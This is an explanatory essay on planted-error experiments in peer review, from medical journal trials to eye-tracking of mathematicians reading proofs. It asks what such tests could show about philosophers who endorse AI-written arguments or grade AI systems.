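# Planted errors and control items as tests of whether expert reviewers check the reasoning

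## What is a planted-error test, and what can it show?

In a planted-error test, experimenters deliberately put a flaw into a text, ask expert reviewers to judge the text, and record whether they find the flaw. Medical journals have run such tests on their own reviewers since the 1990s. The method also bears on the newer question of whether philosophers who endorse an argument produced by an AI system have worked through it.

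Suppose an AI system writes an argument about the moral standing of animals, and ten philosophers read it and report that it succeeds. They may have checked each step and found that the argument holds. Or the fluent prose may have persuaded them, or they may have trusted the system because it has a reputation for careful philosophy and they were short of time. The ten endorsements look the same in each case. Asking the philosophers may not help, since someone who accepted a fluent text without checking it can sincerely believe that she examined it.

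A philosopher's endorsement is evidence for an argument only if the philosopher would have been less likely to endorse a bad one. If ten philosophers all relied on the same reputation, their endorsements together may be little more evidence than one of them alone. How far this holds in general is contested, and *When experts disagree* (2006) argues against a principle of this kind. On any view, though, it helps to know how the ten reached their verdict.

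### One argument, changed in three ways

Let the core of the argument be this: any being that can suffer has moral claims on us; octopuses can suffer; so octopuses have moral claims on us. Now change the first premise to "only a being that can suffer has moral claims on us". The conclusion is the same and so is nearly all the wording, but the reasons no longer support the conclusion. The capacity to suffer has become a requirement for having moral claims, and a being can meet one requirement while failing another. (Only citizens may vote, and a citizen aged five still may not.)

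The misplaced "only" is a *planted error*, a flaw that the experimenters deliberately put into a text, so they know where it is and what is wrong. The copy with the error is the *flawed version* and the copy without it is the *intact version*. The conclusion of the intact version may still be false. For example, a philosopher who thinks that only beings capable of reasoning have moral claims will reject the first premise of the intact version too, and she may be right.

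With the two versions, the experimenters can change the argument and leave the rest alone. They can also keep the argument and change its *polish*, the features of wording and presentation that make a text easy or impressive to read. Psychologists call this ease "fluency". Or they can keep every word and change the *source label*, which is whatever the reviewer learns about who or what wrote the text. These changes let the experimenters distinguish between the three explanations of the ten endorsements.

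| Why the philosophers endorsed the argument | Experimenters insert a flaw | Experimenters make the prose clumsy | Experimenters change the source label |
|---|---|---|---|
| They checked the reasoning | Endorsements fall, so far as reviewers find the flaw | No change | No change |
| Good prose carried them along | No change | Endorsements fall | No change |
| They trusted the source | No change | No change | Endorsements rise or fall with the standing of the new source |

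Real reviewers will be mixtures of these pure cases. A philosopher might check the steps in her own field and take the rest on trust. A label can also affect how closely a reviewer checks, since someone who distrusts AI systems may read more carefully after learning that one of them wrote the text. Reading the intact version also changes how a reviewer reads the flawed one, so the experimenters have to divide the reviewers into groups at random and compare the groups. They learn how often reviewers of a certain kind respond to a certain change, but it is harder to tell whether a particular philosopher checked a particular argument.

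Both alternatives to checking are plausible. In the comments on *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Matthew Braham recalled marking 49 handwritten answers to one ethics question and noticing that he was lenient when the handwriting was elegant and harsh when it was messy. Another commenter, posting as Meme, had found some of the reasoning in a text by Claude, Anthropic's language model, hard to follow, and realised that they had no confidence it made sense. With human authors, Meme had always assumed that a difficult passage would be worth the effort. These are anecdotes, and the first concerns handwriting rather than prose, but the second describes a reader who would pass over a planted error in a human author's paper and notice it in an AI system's.

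### Checking, endorsing and agreeing

*Checking* means working out whether the stated reasons support the conclusion. An *endorsement* is a reviewer's statement that an argument succeeds, and the experimenters have to record it separately from whether the reviewer agrees with the conclusion. Many philosophers who believe that octopuses have moral claims on us would reject the argument with the stray "only" if they noticed the word.

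A planted-error test presupposes that people can judge an argument without first settling the question it addresses. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) defend that assumption in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 criticisms of short position texts, many of them philosophical, and had experts rate each one. They point out that we can assess objections to utilitarianism even though nobody knows whether it is the right moral theory. For example, the objection that it breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite is sensible in general, but nearly irrelevant against someone who has confined the theory to finite cases. They admit that the assumption is hard to justify theoretically and that the ratings are still somewhat subjective. The assumption can be weaker for a planted error, since the experimenters need agreement only about one step, which they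 chose.

An example from the same dataset shows why a verdict alone is not enough evidence. The argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is a mistake because the premise only reports Aunt Dahlia's belief without endorsing it. Another critic objects that the second premise is itself a moral claim, because calling all of her beliefs true implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three raters each gave the second objection 1 out of 1 for strength, and gave the first 0, 0 and 0.1.

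Both critics reject the argument, so counting rejections would give them equal credit. A planted-error test therefore requires a *located objection*, a written criticism that names the planted error and explains why it is an error.

### Control items and blinding

A reviewer who objects to the premise containing the planted error may not have noticed the error, since someone who objects to every premise will object to that one too. So the experimenters also show some reviewers the intact version, called the *intact control*. If reviewers fault the first premise about as often, and in much the same terms, whether or not it contains the "only", their objections are not evidence that they saw the error.

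A *human-authored control* is a text written by a person and matched to the AI-written one in topic, thesis, length and difficulty. It tests whether reviewers miss more errors in AI-written arguments than in human ones. If they miss just as many in both, the problem is with reviewing and has little to do with AI. The matching has to be close. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written criticisms in their dataset were disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves, in a recognisable style, were almost always strong. A judge could therefore do well by recognising the style, without assessing the arguments.

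*Blinding* means withholding information that might sway people's judgement. In these tests it usually means hiding the author's identity from the reviewers, but whoever scores the reviews also shouldn't know which version each reviewer read. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each criticism from their raters after seeing that knowing the source could distort the ratings. They report that it was often still obvious when a language model had written a criticism. Experimenters who want reviewers to be blind to authorship therefore also have to deal with signs of it in the wording.

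### Is it a fault to be moved by the source?

Some philosophers would object to treating source and wording as distractions. Eric Schwitzgebel of the University of California, Riverside, whose argument the Daily Nous post reports, holds that authorship is evidence about the quality of evidence. He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers have limited time and limited knowledge outside their specialities. He argues that they therefore have more reason to take a text seriously if an expert chose the words than if the expert only approved a model's draft.

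A planted-error test is useful even if reviewers have good reason to trust a source. An endorsement based on trust reflects what the reviewer already believed about the source, so it is a mistake to count it as a fresh examination of the argument. The test measures how much of an endorsement came from trust and how much from checking the argument. Missing the error doesn't show that the reviewer was wrong to trust the source.

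The philosopher Daniel Kaufman goes further. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman (2026) argues that philosophy is closer to literature than to a science. He sees it as an expression of a particular thinker's history and voice, so the source of the ideas and the way their author puts them are crucial. If he is right, a reviewer may properly value a text for qualities that no planted error would affect. But judging that a paper is worth reading for its voice is different from judging that its premises support its conclusion, and "endorsement" here means the second judgement. Kaufman's view is a stronger objection to tests that rewrite the prose. Changing the wording in philosophy very often changes the argument, so experimenters who mean to change only the polish will have to show that the argument stayed the same.

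### Endorsement in journals

Most expert endorsement of academic work comes through peer review. A journal editor either rejects a submitted manuscript at once or invites specialists to referee it, usually without pay. The referees write comments and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, but the editor decides. Many philosophy journals hide the author's name from the referees, who may now also wonder whether a person or an AI wrote the paper. Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees with suspicions to collect suspect passages and write to the editor. It advises against AI detectors because their accuracy is doubtful and using them may breach the manuscript's confidentiality.

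Referees judge things such as a paper's originality and importance as well as its validity, and they can recommend a paper without checking much of it. Russell Poldrack, a scientist whom an error-hunting project recruited to look for mistakes in a paper by Jan Wessel, told The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that the work was "totally different" from ordinary peer review. He was looking very closely at whether what Wessel had done was correct, rather than picking apart the design and interpretation. This is one person's experience in an empirical science, but it is a reason not to assume that referees who recommended a paper also checked it.

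### Philosophers as graders of AI systems

This puzzle about journals now also applies to philosophy written by AI. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* has knowingly published an article that Claude mostly wrote. Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he likens his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor with a PhD student. An *AI philosophy competition* judged by a committee of philosophers is accepting entries until 31 October 2026. Under one proposal, philosophers' judgements of AI systems would have much greater consequences than deciding a publication or a prize.

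*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions. One of his conditions is that the systems be good at philosophy, and he proposes surveying professional philosophers on whether AI systems are better at it than the best humans. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI.

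Bentham's Bulldog's follow-up post, *Can AI do philosophy?*, describes possible ways to develop such systems. Philosophical answers are mostly unverifiable, so developers can't just train a system on correct ones. One proposal is an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers would design evaluations and grade AI systems for philosophical competence, and developers would modify the systems to improve it. If philosophers can recognise work somewhat better than their own, this should produce systems somewhat better than most philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. Graders would assess the quality of the reasoning whether or not they agreed with the answer, though they would treat a sufficiently absurd answer as a sign that the reasoning went wrong.

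The ladder depends on the premise that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Bentham's Bulldog argues, for example, that it is easier to know that the work of Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last half-century, is very good than to work at his level. That seems true, but one reader may know it from following Parfit's arguments and seeing how they answer the objections, while another knows only that the profession admires him. Only the first reader has the ability that the ladder requires of graders, because a new AI system will have either no record of careful philosophy for them to rely on or a reputation earned at something else.

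Developers adjust a system towards whatever earns high grades. If philosophers mistakenly give high grades to impressive prose, the adjustments produce a system that writes impressive prose, and that system then grades its successor. One safeguard in the proposal is to train several systems and trust them where they converge. This would do little against a weakness that all of them took over from the same human graders, because they would converge on that weakness too.

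AI graders can also go wrong on their own. Cooper and colleagues had Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rate the mistaken objection that the first premise of the Aunt Dahlia argument contains an "ought". The model gave the objection 0.9 out of 1 overall and praised it as "focused" and "devastating", while the human raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05. This is a clear example of a grader rewarding a criticism for sounding like a good one, though it was among the model's largest errors on the dataset and newer models may well avoid it.

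Adelstein himself has doubts about the plan. The ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian may be equally competent, in which case growing competence would never lead them to the same conclusion. Recognising good philosophy might also stop being easier than doing it above some level of competence. A planted-error test cannot settle either question, but it can examine the plan's first step by showing whether philosophers' grades fall when the reasoning gets worse and the prose stays as good. Even this evidence is limited, because experimenters can plant only errors they understand, while the plan asks philosophers to judge work better than any they could have written.

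## What did medical journals find when they sent reviewers flawed manuscripts?

Most of the manuscripts in the medical tests reported a randomised controlled trial, a study in which chance decides which patients get a treatment. Medicine has fairly settled rules for running and reporting such trials. An experimenter can therefore break a rule on purpose and expect competent reviewers to agree that it is an error, which is harder to do in philosophy.

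### Two tests from 1998

Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a manuscript about a fictitious trial in which intravenous propranolol, a heart drug, reduced the pain of acute migraine. They planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who returned a review, 199 recommended acceptance, rejection or revision.

| Recommendation | Number of reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
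|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

Reviewers who wanted to accept the paper found fewer than two of the ten major errors on average, and those who wanted to reject it found about four. Presumably some reviewers rejected the paper because of the errors they found. But a reviewer who disliked the paper from the start would have had more reason to look for errors and write them down. We can't tell these explanations apart from the figures, because every reviewer read the same text.

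One of the errors, very close to what a philosopher would be checking for, was that the manuscript's results did not support its conclusions. About 65 reviewers realised this, and the other 68% did not. Since 117 reviewers recommended rejection, at least 50 of them must have reached the right verdict without noticing that the conclusions didn't follow.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had already accepted, and sent it to reviewers. They mainly wanted to find out whether reviewers do better work when they don't know who the authors are, or when they have to sign their reports. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016), a systematic review of such trials, describes the design. Each of four groups of reviewers had a different combination of known or hidden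 authors and signed or anonymous reports. A fifth group received the paper in the usual way and did not know about the experiment.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn approached 420 reviewers and received 221 reports. Reviewers commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, and group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a clear difference to what they found. Reviewers who knew the authors' names recommended rejection somewhat more often, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. When Bruce and colleagues pooled the trials that hid authors' names, they found no effect on rejection.

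Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, later recalled that nobody had found more than five of the eight errors, though he misremembered the number of reviewers as 300. One of the reviewers replied in a letter to Times Higher Education, saying that they had not known about the experiment, had listed three fatal flaws, and had offered to look for more if the editors wanted them. A reviewer can therefore score three out of eight because they considered three flaws enough and stopped looking.

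### Three papers, nine major errors each

The BMJ then ran a much more thorough test. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial of whether training improves reviewers, with planted errors as one of the measures. The researchers considered 1,256 reviewers, of whom 609 agreed to take part (a later paper on the same trial gives 607).

The researchers chose three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of some way of organising clinical work. The papers dealt with medical records and communication, which matter in every branch of medicine, so that few reviewers would lack the knowledge to judge them. The researchers removed the authors' names and changed the titles and any mention of where the trial took place. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper. Every reviewer received the same three papers in the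 same order, several months apart, with the journal's standard guidance and a request to reply within three weeks. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, and the journal did not pay them.

Two researchers independently counted the major errors reported in each review, without knowing who had written it or which group the reviewer belonged to. The score was the average of their two counts, which had a correlation of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement). Pairs of editors also rated the overall quality of each review, using an eight-item questionnaire on things such as how well the reviewer discussed the methods and supported the criticisms. The editors' agreement was lower, at 0.65. It seems to be easier to agree on whether a reviewer found a known error than on how good the review is, which is a practical reason for scoring located objections.

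Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. That is roughly three in ten, close to the share of major errors Baxt's reviewers found and a little above the quarter Godlee's reviewers found. Counting the minor errors too did not change the results.

Reviewers varied widely around the average of 2.58 major errors found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article critical of peer review, gives the standard deviation, a measure of spread, as 1.9. With a spread that large, it was unremarkable for one reviewer to find a single major error and another to find four, and an editor with two reports on a paper could easily have had one of each.

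The averages may overstate how many errors BMJ reviewers in general find. About half of the reviewers the researchers considered did not take part, and those who did may not have been typical. Weaker participants also tended to drop out. Those who reviewed only the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who went on to later papers. However, reviewers may have put less effort into an unpaid exercise than into a real submission. They may also have tried harder because they knew they were being studied, and the researchers could not tell which effect was larger.

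Some participants searched the literature and discovered that the papers came from published articles. Schroter and colleagues report that some of them assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that somebody had corrupted the text and looked harder for errors. An experimenter who averaged over both groups might wrongly conclude that knowing the source had no effect.

### Which errors did they find?

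In a second paper, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), the same team, Schroter, Black and colleagues, examined individual errors. Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three test papers. Suppose a clinic tests a new appointment letter and lets the receptionist decide which patients receive it. If she gives it to the patients who seem most organised, they may turn up more often whether or not the letter works.

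More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found the biased randomisation. Fewer than 40% of the other reviewers found it in any of the papers, and they found fewer errors overall. Baxt's table shows the same relation between verdicts and errors. Still, a substantial minority of the rejecting reviewers did not report the most commonly noticed fault in the paper. They may have seen it and thought their other criticisms were enough, but an editor reading their reports would not have learned of it.

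Reviewers were worse at finding errors that concerned the study's context, and the researchers warn editors about these in particular. One possible explanation is that biased randomisation is a standard fault in trials, so reviewers know to look for it and can often find it in the description of the methods. To notice that a paper has misjudged its context, a reviewer may need to know things that the paper leaves out. If so, a reviewer could check every step in the paper and still miss a major error.

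The researchers chose which errors to plant, which is one reason not to treat "three in ten" as a measure of how well experts check in general. The average would probably have been higher if all nine errors had been as familiar as biased randomisation, and lower if all nine had been errors of context.

### What did training change?

After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full day of training on what BMJ editors want from a review and how to assess a randomised trial. A second group received exercises on the same material to work through at home. The control group received no training. Reviewers got the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that.

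| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Training day | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, the self-taught reviewers found on average one more major error than the control group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.65 to 1.37, so the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. The training day produced a similar gain of 0.83. Both gains were large relative to the control group's score, but the trained reviewers still missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

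On the third paper the gains shrank to 0.66 and 0.47. After allowing for the reviewers' scores on the first paper and for the number of comparisons, Schroter and colleagues could no longer rule out chance, and they conclude that the evidence of a benefit had disappeared. Both trained groups found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, so the table does not support the idea that they had forgotten their training. The gap narrowed because the untrained group improved by more. The untrained reviewers may have learned from practice, or the errors in the third paper may have been easier to spot. Some of the weaker reviewers may also have dropped out.

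The effect on recommendations lasted longer. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 84% of those who had attended the training day and 76% of the control group. On the third paper, the figures were 91% for the self-taught group and 74% for the control group. The researchers regarded rejection as the right recommendation for papers this bad. But the trial included no intact paper for comparison, so it is unclear whether the self-taught reviewers had become better at telling bad papers from good ones or only harsher.

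The quality of the reviews barely changed. On the second paper, the self-taught group scored 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the control group scored 2.56. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.4 would not matter to an editor. Even this small difference may partly reflect who returned the second review. The researchers suggest that reviewers who had not used the training package may have failed to return it, which would have left the more diligent reviewers in the self-taught group.

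Of the reviewers who attended a training day and answered the question, 81% expected their reviews to improve, as did 82% of those in the self-taught group who completed the second review. They did find more errors for a while, but their confidence was a poor guide to how much they would improve or for how long.

If a short course does little, a journal might instead choose its reviewers more carefully. Callaham, one of Baxt's co-authors, compared editors' ratings of reviewers with how well the reviewers did on a fictitious manuscript. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. The ability to detect flaws correlated poorly with how often a reviewer recommended acceptance and with how often the recommendation matched the journal's decision. The result on acceptance supports the worry about the self-taught group, because it suggests that harsh reviewers are not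 reliably the ones who notice errors. The result on agreement is relevant to panels of philosophers, since a reviewer whose verdicts usually match everyone else's may not be better at checking than one who often disagrees.

### The same errors with a more welcome result

Emerson and colleagues (2010) varied the findings between two versions of a manuscript, whereas in the tests described so far every reviewer of a given manuscript read the same findings. The manuscript was a made-up report of a well-designed randomised trial. The trial showed a difference in its main outcome in the "positive" version but not in the "no-difference" version. The rest of the text was identical, including the description of the methods and five planted errors. Science News' *Journal bias* describes the errors as subtle mistakes that a trained reviewer would need to read carefully to find.

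Two orthopaedic journals sent each of 238 reviewers one of the two versions at random, and 210 returned a review. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 of the five errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive version. They were also more likely to recommend publishing the positive version (97.3% versus 80.0%), and they gave its methods a higher average score (8.24 versus 7.53), although both versions described the same methods.

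Part of the gap in detected errors could reflect a sensible use of limited attention. When a trial finds no difference between two treatments, a careful reviewer will ask whether it was large enough to detect one, and may notice other problems while checking. This explains the methods scores less easily, because a trial's result doesn't change the quality of its design. Whatever the reviewers' reasons, readers of the positive version are also left with a less thorough check.

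This experiment helps explain why reviewers in Baxt's table who wanted to accept the paper had found fewer errors. Emerson and colleagues changed only the result, and reviewers liked one version more and found fewer errors in it. So errors that change reviewers' minds may be only part of the reason, and reviewers who already like a paper may also look less hard for its faults.

Philosophy reviewers may be similarly lenient toward conclusions they find attractive. A philosopher who welcomes a new argument for the moral claims of octopuses may read its premises more leniently than those of an argument against them. This is an extrapolation, since a positive trial result is attractive because it seems more interesting or useful, and the orthopaedic reviewers need not have believed it beforehand. But experimenters still have a reason to plant the same kind of error in arguments for opposed conclusions.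 If they used only conclusions that most of their reviewers liked, they might mistake leniency for a lack of skill.

The orthopaedic figures also show how much the results depend on the manuscript. At the BMJ, most reviewers recommended rejecting papers with nine major errors, even though they reported only about three. At the orthopaedic journals, most recommended publishing a well-designed trial with five subtle errors, and the average reviewer found less than one of them. The two teams planted different errors in papers of very different quality, so the detection rates can't show whether orthopaedic reviewers are worse. The comparison within Emerson's trial is more informative, because the errors stayed the same and only the result changed.

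### How rare are these tests?

Bruce and colleagues searched for every randomised trial, up to June 2015, of a way to improve peer review at biomedical journals. They found only 22 among 4,592 records. At least two of these, Godlee's and Schroter's, used manuscripts with planted errors. Most of the 22 used real journal submissions. Nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with one, so the researchers in those trials generally rated the quality of the reviews or of the final paper instead.

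The 22 trials do not include Baxt's test, which had no randomised comparison, or trials of reviewers' bias, such as Emerson's, which the review excluded. Even so, the evidence is thin for a practice on which so much of science relies, and only seven of the trials had appeared since 2004. Bruce and colleagues found that training did not improve the quality of reviews overall. Adding a statistician to the reviewers did improve the final papers, which suggests that finding a reviewer with the right expertise may help more than giving existing reviewers a short course. In a survey of randomised experiments on peer review, revised in January 2026, Boudreau still describes causal research on the subject as limited.

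Researchers have also used planted errors for teaching. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) recruited 78 residents (doctors in specialist training) from nine American neurology programmes. They planted ten errors in each of five papers from the journal *Neurology*, mostly by breaking the published guidelines for reporting that type of study. The residents reviewed the papers at two-month intervals. Half had a mentor who was supposed to discuss each review with them afterwards, and the other half worked alone.

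The main outcome was the change in the residents' scores on a test of statistics and research methods. The researchers did not set the number of planted errors found as an outcome, so the trial can't be compared directly with the BMJ's. Scores fell in both groups, from an average of 66% before the reviews to 55% afterwards, though the second test used different questions and may have been harder. The fall was slightly smaller with a mentor, but that difference and the small difference in the quality of the final reviews could easily have been due to chance. Only 21 of the 78 residents completed all five reviews, so the trial might have missed a modest benefit. When asked whether taking part had improved their understanding of research methods, the mentored residents nevertheless gave a higher average answer (3.69 out of 5) than those without a mentor (2.61).

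## What can be concluded when a reviewer misses a planted error?

BMJ reviewers failed to report about seven in ten of the major errors in their test papers. A written review alone rarely shows whether the reviewer missed an error because she didn't check the paper properly. She may instead have stopped looking once she had enough to reject the paper, or she may lack the expertise to recognise the error. She may also have noticed it and thought it minor, or corrected it in her head without realising. Experimenters therefore need other measurements to distinguish these possibilities.

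### Stopping after finding enough

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care health sciences at Oxford, was the BMJ reviewer who listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. She wrote to Times Higher Education in reply to Richard Smith, who had cited the experiment in 2015 as evidence that peer review doesn't work. The BMJ never took up her offer, and she presumed that the study's protocol took no account of covering letters. She thought many other reviewers would also have written just enough to get the paper rejected and gone back to their own work.

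Her letter is one person's recollection of an experiment published 17 years earlier, but the behaviour she describes is sensible, because an editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. Stopping early can't explain every miss, however. Reviewers who recommend acceptance haven't found enough to reject the paper, so they don't have that reason to stop. The 15 reviewers who wanted to accept Baxt's migraine paper had found fewer than two of its ten major errors on average.

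More broadly, Greenhalgh accused the BMJ's staff of treating review as a technical task of spotting errors rather than a scholarly task of interpretation and judgement. She added that artificial studies remove review from its social context and tend to confirm what their designers already believed. These are good reasons not to judge referees by how many planted errors they find, but weaker objections to testing only whether they checked a particular step.

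Experimenters can accept a reviewer's offer to look more closely, which the BMJ did not do. After the first review, they can ask for any further objections. If the reviewer then names the planted error, she was able to find it and had probably stopped early. The request also gives reviewers a hint that there is something left to find, so experimenters should make it to reviewers of the intact version too. If the reviewer's first list contained three well-explained objections to other parts of the text, she had examined at least those parts.

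Similarly, radiologists who find one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another, even one they would often detect on its own. Researchers in the 1960s called this "satisfaction of search" and assumed that radiologists stopped looking too soon. According to the review *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, nobody tested this assumption for about 30 years. When researchers did, they found that radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. Other explanations then gained support, such as that the first discovery makes people look for more of the same kind, or that it uses up attention they need for the rest of the image.

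Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, have revived the original explanation. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles, some easy to see and others hard. They asked 60 people without medical training, and a smaller group of working radiologists, to find every face while averaging no more than 30 seconds per picture. Both groups missed more of the hard faces when the picture also contained an easy one. People tended to end the search early after finding the easy face, and those who stopped soonest showed the largest effect.

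These experiments suggest that finding one flaw can cause a reviewer to miss the next, even if she keeps looking, although reading an argument differs from searching a picture and philosophers seldom have to review anything in 30 seconds. A philosopher who has just noticed that a word changes meaning may keep looking for ambiguous words and overlook an invalid step. Experimenters can reduce this problem by planting only one error in each text and choosing texts without conspicuous flaws of their own.

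### Lacking the skill

Readers of a mathematical proof, like readers of a philosophical argument, have to judge whether each step follows. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave six short purported proofs to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough University. Each participant read the proofs alone on a screen, with no time limit, and judged each one valid or invalid. Cameras hidden in the screen recorded their eye movements.

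One purported proof was meant to show that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The theorem is true, but the proof relies on the false claim that every number leaving a remainder of 1 has a prime factor that also does. The number 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected the proof, while 8 of the 18 students accepted it.

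The two groups did not differ reliably in how long they spent on the six proofs, so there is no sign that the students made mistakes because they rushed. They may have read every line and not known how to test the false one. If a reviewer lacks the relevant skill, missing an error is weak evidence about how diligently she checked.

A separate test can detect whether a reviewer lacks the skill to recognise the planted error. After the review, the experimenters show her the crucial step by itself, such as "only a being that can suffer has moral claims on us; octopuses can suffer; so octopuses have moral claims on us". If she accepts it, she probably lacks the skill to find the same error in a long text. If she rejects it, she missed the error for some other reason. Passing the test shows only that she can recognise the error when she has nothing else to attend to, and an error is much easier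 to find in three lines than in thirty pages. The test has to come after the review because it would reveal what to look for.

### Different standards

The mathematicians agreed that three of the six proofs were invalid, and those were the ones with clear mistakes. They split seven to five on two of the others and six to six on the last. One of the disputed proofs is meant to show that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. It goes straight from the fact that n × n equals 3 times some whole number to the conclusion that 3 divides n. The step is correct because 3 is prime and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but the proof leaves this out. One mathematician might accept the proof because every competent reader knows the missing fact, and another might reject it because that fact is almost all that needed proving, though both may have read it equally carefully.

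Twelve people are a small sample, but 109 research mathematicians also disagreed substantially about whether a single purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*). If mathematicians disagree about what a short proof may leave out, philosophers will probably also disagree about what an argument may leave out.

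Inglis and Alcock consider two explanations for such disagreements. Some mathematicians may have missed a problem that others saw, or the mathematicians may have had different standards for a valid proof. Inglis and Alcock suggest that in the first case, two people who disagreed should quickly agree once they discuss it.

If a reviewer submits her review without mentioning the planted error, experimenters can then show her the passage and ask whether the step follows and how much it matters if it doesn't. A reviewer who immediately sees the problem and withdraws her endorsement had probably missed it. If she explains that the slip is harmless because the author could easily repair it, she disagrees with the experimenters about its importance, and they may have planted a weaker error than they intended.

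It is harder to find out whether the reviewer had noticed the problem before anyone asked. Few people like to admit that they overlooked something, and an error may feel obvious once they have seen it. The experimenters can ask the same question of reviewers who read the version without the planted error, to see how many claim to have noticed a problem that wasn't there. Notes that reviewers made while reading are better evidence, because they were written before anyone pointed out the passage.

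### Repairing the argument without saying so

Readers of proofs often have to supply reasons that the author left out. Inglis and Alcock describe earlier work by Keith Weber, who observed mathematicians filling such gaps with examples and informal arguments that clearly differed from what the author had in mind. A philosopher reading an argument about octopuses may similarly read "only a being that can suffer" as "any being that can suffer", because she knows the argument needs the first premise to mean that. She may deliberately correct "only" as a slip, or she may never notice the word.

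To detect a repair, the experimenters can ask the reviewer to write out the premises in her own words. If she writes "any being that can suffer has moral claims on us", she endorsed a better argument than the one in the text, and she may have checked it carefully. Asking before the verdict could make her read more closely than usual, so it is safer to ask immediately afterwards, with the text out of sight. Some changes will then be memory lapses, and the experimenters can estimate how many by giving the same task to reviewers of the intact version.

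How much a silent repair matters depends on who relies on the verdict. A journal editor may lose little if the author later corrects the slip. But if philosophers are grading an AI system's reasoning, as in the ladder proposed by Bentham's Bulldog, a silent repair gives the system credit for reasoning that the grader did. Developers would then have less reason to correct the system's weakness.

| Possible reason for the miss | Measurements that could reveal it |
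|---|---|
| She stopped after finding enough to reject the text | Located objections to its other flaws; a request for further objections |
| She lacked the skill | The same step by itself in a separate test |
| She noticed the flaw but thought it minor | A follow-up question about the passage; notes made while reading |
| She repaired the argument silently | The premises restated in her own words |
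| She did not examine the passage | Reading time; eye-tracking |

### What can reading times and eye movements show?

A reviewer who spends two minutes on a thirty-page paper can't have checked its arguments. Long reading times are less informative, because a reviewer can spend an hour confused or making notes on something else.

In an eye-tracking study, Inglis and Alcock found that the students spent 55% of their time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, who spent more time on the words, where most of the logical connections are. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

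Inglis and Alcock then returned to the proof about primes and separated the steps that needed a reason from those that didn't, such as a line that introduces a definition. They counted how often a reader looked from a line to the one before it and back again. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for the steps that needed a reason than for those that didn't, while the difference for the students was 5.0. We would expect this if the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reasons that link one line to the next. Eye movements like these are probably the most direct evidence an outside observer can get that someone is checking an argument.

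Eye movements don't show why a reader looked at a line or whether she understood it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between the eye movements of people told to judge whether proofs were valid and those of people told to understand them. Perhaps understanding a proof involves most of the work of checking it. Even if a philosopher's eye movements suggest that she is reading carefully, experimenters can't infer from them that she is looking for mistakes.

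Researchers have also disagreed about what the recordings show. Many of the mathematicians Weber interviewed said they first skim a proof for its structure and then read it line by line. Inglis and Alcock found no sign of this initial skim. On average, their mathematicians were halfway through their reading time when they first looked at a proof's last line. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements did not match this.

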